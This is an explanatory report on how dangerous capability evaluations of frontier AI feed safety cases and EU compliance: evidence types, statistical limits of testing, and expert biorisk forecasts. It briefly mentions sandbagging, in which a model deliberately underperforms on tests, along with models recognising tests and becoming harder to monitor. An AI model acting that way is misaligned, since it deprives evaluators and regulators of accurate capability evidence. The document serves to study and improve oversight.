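# Evidence from dangerous capability evaluations: model-independent evidence, validity, reproducibility and the reporting of uncertainty

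## Dangerous capability evaluations and the safety cases that use them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as complete an attack on a computer network or guide someone through work on a biological weapon. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The results inform decisions about release. If a model fails the tests, its developer will usually argue that it can be released without special safeguards. If it passes, the developer has to add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. Any fault in a test that lowers the score therefore makes the model look safer.

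Capability differs from propensity, which is a model's tendency to do something when left to itself, and from the strength of the model's safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be capable of answering detailed questions about them accurately, so evaluators have to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or only a refusal.

### Forms of evaluation

The quickest dangerous capability evaluations are question sets. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, consists of questions close to what someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack might want to know, and LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research. Such sets are cheap to run but provide little evidence about whether a model could complete a project.

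Agent tasks, in which the model uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal, come closer to that. In cybersecurity the usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a "flag", typically a random string hidden in the target system. Software can score the task by checking whether the model found the string. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network in which an attack has to pass through several stages.

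Two other forms of evaluation need people. In red-teaming, experts probe a model without a fixed script and look for abilities that nobody thought to write a test for. An uplift trial compares how well one group does a task with the model's help and how well another does it without; the difference is the uplift. Both take longer than automated tests, and uplift trials are expensive and hard to run well, but they show more about what would happen outside the laboratory.

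*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment in which developers commonly combine these tests. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the biology benchmarks, the earlier judgment applies to it too. If the new model is stronger, this comparison can't show that it is safe, and the developer may turn to a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. When no such bottleneck remains, the developer can run a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model. In practice, the three assessments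 often overlap or run in parallel.

A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Some frameworks specify safeguards for each threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

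Thresholds of this sort describe what a model would let people do in the world, so someone has to argue from a test score to whether the model has reached the threshold. For a long time, developers left most of that argument unstated.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Safety cases took hold in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the system is treated as unsafe until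 the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

A safety framework, by contrast, is a company-wide policy. A developer can follow its framework fully and still lack a safety case, because a safety case also requires the developer to explain why models below the framework's thresholds are safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what the parts of a safety case might look like for a frontier model. For the objective, they define an unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools, and for further training that uses up to a tenth of the original computing effort. Past those limits, the developer must write a new safety case.

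In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) preferred a qualitative objective. They argued that nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably, and that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field has. That seems right, though, as they concede, a qualitative objective leaves the meaning of "unacceptable" open to interpretation.

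Their template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence:

- Claims are statements about the world. Those at the top are broad and nobody can prove them directly; those at the bottom are narrow enough for a test result to support.
- Arguments connect the levels. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts that together cover it. *Substitution* swaps a claim about one thing for a claim about a similar thing, as when poor performance on a set of test tasks stands in for poor performance in real attacks.
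- Evidence supports the lowest claims. It can be a test result, but also an expert opinion, a mathematical proof or an outside review.
- Defeaters are specific doubts which, if they hold, undermine a claim or a step in the case. Writing them down shows a reader where the case could fail.

Most arguments also need side-claims. A decomposition, for example, works only if the list of parts is complete.

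Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and about as hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### The cyber inability template

A safety case based on an inability argument claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The main alternatives are control arguments, which claim that the model could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it, and trustworthiness arguments, which claim that it could but will consistently behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because they considered it the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and they noted that developers at the time largely relied on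 it, whether openly or implicitly.

The safety case's top claim is that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides into two subclaims, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks, meaning attacks unlike any that defenders have seen. Every attack is one or the other, so the two subclaims together cover all attacks.

Only the claim about conventional attacks rests on capability tests. Its chain runs as follows.

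1. *Risk model.* A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
2. *Proxy task.* Evaluators cannot try this on a real power grid. They use two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, on the assumption that performance there tracks performance in real attacks.
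3. *Performance threshold.* To learn what score corresponds to what level of skill, evaluators ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same suites with nothing but internet search.
4. *Test score.* The model attempts the suites, alone or with a person. The claim at the bottom of the chain is now narrow enough to check: the model did not score above the apprentice baseline.

Nearly every link in the argument has defeaters. National security agencies may know of attack methods that never reach the people who draw up the risk models. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to do badly. Volunteers in a baseline study lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. The score may understate the model's capability if the evaluators did too little elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability through prompts, tools, computing time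 or fine-tuning (further training on a specific kind of task). A hostile state with a private database of vulnerabilities could fine-tune the model better than the evaluators did. The template deals with gaps in elicitation mainly by setting a conservative threshold, low enough that a model performing somewhat better in real use would still do no serious harm.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and they list this among the template's shortcomings. It matters because a safety case can be fairly weak even when each of its claims is likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the case depends on six claims: that the risk models, the proxy tasks, the thresholds and the test set-ups are adequate, that elicitation was thorough, and that the score contains no error. If each is 95% likely to hold, independently of the others, the probability that all six hold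 is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

The claim about novel attacks is that they pose no unacceptable risk, which is weaker than claiming that the model cannot produce them. Evaluators cannot write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the evidence is instead monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This claim also has defeaters. Harm may arrive faster than monitoring can catch it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its own product. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can copy the model, so withdrawing it no longer works.

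Under the template, developers should test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that cannot enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. This reasoning is sound for attacks that differ in the skill they require, but it fits poorly when a model lets an existing expert attack many more targets without making anyone more skilled. Goemans and colleagues list scale and frequency as topics for further work.

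### The EU Code of Practice

This kind of reasoning now has a legal setting in the European Union, where the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a way to do this. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

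The chapter concerns few companies. A model is presumed to fall under the systemic-risk rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would qualify, and warned that this computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

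Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The benefit of signing is somewhat unclear. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, and the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. But under the Code's own text, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

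Signatories commit to a fixed sequence before they put a model on the market. They first identify its systemic risks. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could come about. They then analyse the risk by gathering information not tied to any one model, running model evaluations, modelling the paths to harm, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. Monitoring after release continues to provide information for this analysis.

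The next stage is acceptance. Each signatory defines measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, much like capability thresholds, and at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. It compares the model with these tiers and leaves a safety margin, a gap between the assessed risk and the acceptable limit to allow for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again from risk identification. It reports the outcome to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, which must justify why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report is therefore close to a safety case with its defeaters. However, because signatories set their own tiers, the Code fixes the procedure but largely lets them decide how much risk is tolerable.

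Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office still prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month, covering safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further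 details about safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### Why the evidence is under strain in 2026

These enforcement powers arrived as inability arguments were becoming harder to support. One reason is saturation. Once leading models all score near the top of a test, it no longer separates them, and developers have to write a harder one. A saturated test cannot show that a model lacks a capability, or how far past the threshold the model has gone.

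Some models have also crossed the thresholds themselves. OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry, according to a determination quoted by the commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer in that position can no longer claim inability in those domains. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds, according to Zvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The effect on a safety case is similar, because the developer bears the burden of proof and "cannot rule out" does not establish inability.

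Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out numbered claims like a safety case, shows what replaces the argument from inability. Its section on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm. Capability tests still matter, because another claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists two limitations: this claim may be wrong, and models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

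So an argument from safeguards still depends on knowing what a model can do. The credibility of any such argument depends on what evidence a developer needs from beyond the model being assessed, whether a test measures the capability it is meant to measure, whether repeating the test would give the same result, and how sure anyone can be of the conclusion.

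## What counts as model-independent evidence

Some of the evidence in a safety case would be the same whichever model the developer had built. The European Commission's Code of Practice calls this "model-independent information", meaning data, research and other information that is not tied to a specific model but can help in assessing and mitigating risk for several models. The number of people trained to grow viruses and the record of past cyberattacks on hospitals both fit this definition, but a model's score on a virology test does not.

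Under the Code, developers use this information to decide which risks to examine, how to design model evaluations and whether a risk is acceptable, so a mistake in it affects all three decisions. For example, a developer that misjudges which laboratory skill holds attackers back will test its model for the wrong skill, and even an accurate score will be of little use.

### The eight methods

Measure 3.1 of the Code gives eight example methods for gathering model-independent information. How thoroughly a developer should use each one depends on the risk.

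Web searches, including open-source intelligence techniques, show what an attacker could find without any AI model. For biological risk, that means published laboratory protocols and suppliers that do not check their customers. For cyber risk, it means published attack code and known vulnerabilities that many organisations have yet to fix. If a model only repeats what a search would find, it adds less danger than its score on a question set suggests.

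Literature reviews show how much researchers have established and how strong their evidence is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) examined research on two threats: large language models (LLMs) that help with information and planning, and specialised AI tools that help make novel biological agents. It found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Such a review can keep an assessor from relying on a weak study, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

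Market analyses cover what other models can do. RAND, an American research organisation, tested seven frontier LLM agents on choosing the right biological design tool for a task, and studied how they used two such tools, EVEscape and ESM3. The developer of another agent could learn from this which steps current agents can complete and which technical barriers remain.

Reviewers check training data for signs that someone has poisoned or tampered with it. The concern is clearest in cybersecurity, where planted examples might teach a model to write code with a hidden weakness.

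Incident records show what attackers have tried and where they failed. Cyber incidents are common enough to reveal patterns. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that bioterrorist attacks have been very rare. The biological record is therefore better suited to case studies than to statistics.

Forecasts of general trends, such as computing use or algorithmic efficiency, help a developer judge how long an assessment will hold. NTI's *Risky Business*, a scan of trends in AI and biology, reports that cloud laboratories and automated platforms are removing the need for years of hands-on training. This matters for any safety case that relies on attackers lacking that training.

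Expert interviews and panels provide judgments where data are scarce, but the answers depend heavily on the panel and the question. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. They rated 18 of the 24 as each having a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since the MIT study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe. Still, a developer could support very different conclusions by choosing which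 panel to cite.

The last method is to consult the public through surveys, lay interviews or community meetings. This can show how vulnerable people are to an attack, for instance whether staff at small firms would recognise a well-written fraudulent email, but it reveals little about whether a model can help make a weapon.

### Telling it apart from other evidence

A quick way to tell whether a finding is model-independent is to ask whether it would still hold if the developer had trained a different model. The result of a dangerous capability evaluation would not, even if the question set came from outside the developer and dozens of other models had been tested on it, because the score describes only the model that was evaluated.

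Monitoring after release also yields evidence about the model in real use. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and searches of known malware and public forums for patterns of use. One developer's findings can later become an incident record for others. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence about how people use Claude, but other developers can also learn from them that blocking users by country will not stop everyone who seeks such help.

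The Code treats evidence from similar models as separate from model-independent evidence. The two are easy to confuse because both come from outside the model under assessment. However, a finding about an older model applies to a new one only if the models are alike, and the developer has to examine the new model to show that they are.

### Borrowing from a similar model

The European Commission's Code sets rules for this borrowing that apply to each risk separately. The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must either have gone on the market before the Code's publication, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and have its Model Report on file with the AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The Code presumes that developers know their own models well. To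 use another developer's model, a developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the model's weights, which rules out most competitors' closed models.

The new model counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
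3. There is no known difference between the models, for instance in architecture, safeguards or access to tools, that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think it higher.

The developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. In return, it can skip independent external evaluation for that risk. This resembles the relative assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it has legal consequences.

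Relying on evidence from a reference model can fail even when the developer follows the rules. Equal scores on a saturated benchmark prove little. A new model may match the reference model on every question set and still create a new path to harm because it can operate laboratory equipment. The original judgment about the reference model may also turn out to be wrong, which removes the support for every model that relied on it. In that case, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

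The exception for older models is a further weakness. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without any assessment under the Code, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it dangerous. A developer that uses such a reference may be relying only on the absence of known problems rather than on a finding that the model is safe.

### Hard cases

A human expert baseline is model-independent. If teams of virologists take a test, their scores stay the same whichever model takes it next. But the baseline depends on the test, so a developer that rewrites the questions has to recruit experts again.

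Threat models are mostly model-independent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates the conditions under which misuse could happen (the environment), who might attempt it (the threat source) and what the model can do (the capability). One threat source it considers is a group of hundreds of researchers with PhD-level skills and good but not leading facilities. That description holds for any model, whereas the capability has to be tested. The report did not evaluate some capabilities, including autonomous biological research, because no standardised benchmarks existed for them. A threat model drawn up separately from the available tests can reveal dangers that those tests don't measure.

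In an uplift trial run on last year's model, only the participants who worked without the model provide model-independent evidence. Results from those who used it apply to a new model only if the two models are similar. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of novices with internet access but no LLM completed three core laboratory tasks in a 2025 trial by the non-profit Active Site. That figure remains useful even after the models used by the other group are outdated.

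A scaling trend fitted to many models relates performance to a variable such as the amount of computing used in training. It is model-independent because leaving out any one model should barely change the trend. But it only predicts a new model's performance, and the model may perform well above the prediction.

Model-independent evidence includes the capability of freely downloadable models because they are now available to any attacker, though this evidence is harder to classify because it concerns particular models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can use and adapt these models in private, outside any regulatory regime. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. To claim this exemption, a developer still has to test its own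 model. The comparison also needs care in a safety case, because strong open models increase the total risk even though they reduce how much one more release adds to it.

The Code lists reviews of training data among its methods without explaining why. Many developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so a poisoned source in one of these could affect many models, and a review of the shared collection fits the definition of model-independent evidence. The results of reviewing data that only one model learned from would change if the developer had trained a different model, so a safety case should present them as model-specific despite the Code's list.

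### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that shows what expert judgment can provide and how quickly it can become outdated. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of these experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

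The institute's main question to participants was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under thirteen scenarios, each supposing that LLMs had reached a certain test result by early 2026. One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Participants also estimated when LLMs would reach these results and how much safeguards would help.

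| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

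Most survey participants did not expect AI to match the expert team until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. By April, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the team.

The estimates do not quite show that the risk rose fivefold. The experts were imagining a world in which AI reached this level years earlier than they expected. In such a world, AI would probably have advanced faster in other ways too, so the 1.5% may include the effect of much more than skill at troubleshooting. The experts also had not revised their forecasts in light of the o3 result. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same people again to see whether their views had changed as they had predicted.

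The summary's chart shows a 95% confidence interval for each median. The interval indicates how precisely the survey estimated the median, but not how widely the experts disagreed. A later survey by Parry and colleagues gives a better idea of the disagreement. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

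The later survey also asked respondents to predict the result of the Active Site trial, then showed them the actual result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with LLM access would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%, though the groups were too small to establish that either forecasts better than the other.

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Opinion also converged, but some of the agreement may reflect deference to the group, because respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result.

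The first survey's panel underestimated how soon models would do well on a troubleshooting test, and the second survey's panel overestimated how much models would help novices with lab work. Experts who expect a strong test score to bring a large gain in practical skill will overestimate the conditional risk if that gain does not follow. The 1.5% estimate was made before the trial, so it could not account for the trial's results.

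### Three jobs, and how each goes stale

Assessors can use model-independent evidence to set a capability threshold, link a test score to a harm, and choose a prior probability, which is the probability they assign before seeing the test result.

Righetti, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, shows how to derive a threshold from harm. His subject is an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model has six parameters:

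- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could synthesise a virus
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He fills these in from case studies, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. He then supposes that a controlled trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza, and that an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. In that scenario, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion, and meets the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This gives evaluators a figure to test against, whereas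 many thresholds refer only to "significant" help.

Such a threshold becomes outdated when conditions outside the model change. If automated laboratories make hands-on skill less important, more people could synthesise a virus without AI, and the remaining obstacles would matter more. The developer would then have to reconsider both the threshold and the skill it tests for.

A developer can also use the same calculation to turn a trial result into an estimate of the risk of harm. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly probability after the threshold is crossed is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

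Other forecasters estimate a weaker link. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with LLMs and 5% without. The panel's median risk estimate slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas risk rises nearly sevenfold in Righetti's scenario. The two are not strictly comparable, because he also assumes help with attack planning and considers only lone attackers. Still, if a safety case used only one of these estimates, its readers would not see how much the result depends on that choice. Links become outdated when new evidence shows that a test predicts practical skill poorly, and when defences change. Mandatory screening of DNA orders, for example, would lower the expected harm for the same score.

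The probability that a model has a dangerous capability after a negative test result depends on the prior. Suppose a test misses the capability 30% of the time when a model has it, and correctly reports its absence 95% of the time when the model does not. If the prior, based on comparable models on the market, is 80%, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.19), or about 56%. If the prior is 10%, the same result lowers it to about 3%.

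A prior for harm needs an equally exact definition of the event. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population at 0.25% by 2030, or about 0.04% a year. A developer that quoted this figure beside the 0.3% for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be comparing disasters of very different sizes.

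Priors can become outdated within months. The European Commission's Code requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and lets them reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The 2025 biorisk study's premise about the speed of progress stopped holding well within 12 months. Past incidents can also become a poor guide, because attacks have been rare partly because few people had the necessary skills, and a capable model might end that scarcity.

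One response is to forecast more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several frontier AI models estimate biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks every week. The dashboard also gives estimates for faster and slower AI progress. The institute reports that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on its forecasting benchmark. This accuracy offers limited support for estimates of catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to score many forecasts of them. A developer could also end up citing forecasts made partly by the model it is assessing, which would make the evidence less independent.

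## Why a safety case combines both kinds of evidence

A developer that has tested its model thoroughly may wonder why it also needs model-independent evidence, such as a survey of virologists or a history of cyberattacks. The argument for using both kinds of evidence has four premises:

1. Reassuring test results cannot by themselves put a tight enough limit on the chance of a rare catastrophe.
2. One shared cause can make every test of a model go wrong together.
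3. A score shows how much harm might follow only when information from outside the test links the two.
4. Pieces of evidence with different weaknesses add more than repetitions of the same piece.

Each premise is open to a serious objection, and some survive only in a weaker form.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Suppose a model attempts a harmful task 300 times and fails every time. If each attempt independently had a probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluators can therefore give 1% as a 95% upper bound on the model's success rate, but these results don't justify a much lower bound.

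The same calculation for *n* attempts gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

A 1% bound on the success rate is not very reassuring when many people use a model. If 100,000 people a year made a comparable attempt, a 1% success rate would mean 1,000 successes. Evaluators would need three million attempts without a success to lower the bound to one in a million.

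Engineers met this problem long before frontier AI. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met such a standard. They considered an observer who has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without a failure and who started with no opinion about its failure rate. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further *t* hours without failing is

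*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, more than 100,000 years, to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs an even chance of a million must already believe before testing that a million is about that likely, because the test adds almost nothing.

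Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds common faults early but leaves rare ones hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

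A missing capability is not much like a rare fault. Someone who cannot read Greek will not translate a page of it on the thousandth try. Similarly, if a model repeatedly fails at an easy step that every route to the harm requires, a few dozen attempts may be convincing, and three million are unnecessary. This reasoning, which underlies a bottleneck assessment, is largely sound, but it relies on the claim that every route requires that step, which evaluators can only support by studying how attackers work. It also fails for tasks at which a model occasionally succeeds. An attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works can make thousands of attempts, so a success rate of one in 500 may be enough.

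The rule can also be criticised as too pessimistic, because it gives an upper limit and not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such probabilities. A safety case that multiplied two upper bounds together would therefore overstate the risk. But zero successes are also consistent with a true rate of zero, so choosing a figure between zero and the upper bound requires an assumption from outside the test.

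### Shared causes of failure

The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent, but tests on one model often are not. They are subject to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which a single problem can lower every score at once. That problem may be a fault in the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and records its answers), too little elicitation, or sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

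Suppose each of five tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the misses were independent, all five tests would miss it about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault in the harness makes all five tests miss the capability, and that the remaining misses are independent. The chance that every test misses it is then just over 10%, and running fifty tests in the same harness would still leave it at about 10%.

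*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a real example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. With new supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Repeating the original test, however many times, would have confirmed the 5% figure.

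Varying the tests instead of looking for another kind of evidence would help, but probably less than one would hope. Evaluators can change the harness, bring in an outside team, test a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tune it on the task. Safety engineers have long done something similar by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that an error in one version will not be repeated in the others. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that this makes a system more reliable than a single version, but no agreement about how much. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the gain is smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, because different teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder to handle, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

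Changing the set-up also cannot remove a cause that lies in the model, such as deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning can overcome this where people have examples of good work to train on, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has such examples for kinds of attack that humans have not yet discovered. A record of past attacks or a survey of laboratory skills does not depend on how the model behaves during a test.

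### From a score to a harm

Aviation also shows why interpreting a test figure requires outside information. Even a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, according to a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on the fleet's size and years of service, which no test of the software could provide.

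The gap is wider for AI models, because test tasks are only stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can predict a similar result on other questions from the same set. Real attackers do not draw their tasks from that set, so evaluators need other evidence to link the result to real attacks, such as the human baselines in the template by Goemans and colleagues.

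Very realistic tests weaken this premise, but only when the model scores high. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes a working attack, evaluators hardly need an expert panel to tell them it could do damage, although the expected damage still depends on how many people would use the capability and how quickly defenders could respond. A safety case based on inability uses low scores, and a model may fail a realistic test for reasons that would not stop an attacker.

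A bare score can show that one model is better than another at the same tasks, but it cannot show whether either is safe enough.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the earlier estimates of danger after a negative result, also covers a series of tests. Call a model "dangerous" if it has the capability in question and "safe" if it does not. The test has the same error rates as before: a low score has a probability of 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.30 if it is dangerous. With a prior, or starting figure, of 0.20, the probability of danger after one low score is

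(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 0.07

A second low score on an independent test has the same effect again:

(0.20 × 0.30²) / (0.20 × 0.30² + 0.80 × 0.95²) = 0.018 / 0.740 ≈ 0.02

If the second test would miss the capability for the same reason as the first, its score would be low whether or not the model has the capability. The second low score therefore adds no information, and the probability stays near 0.07.

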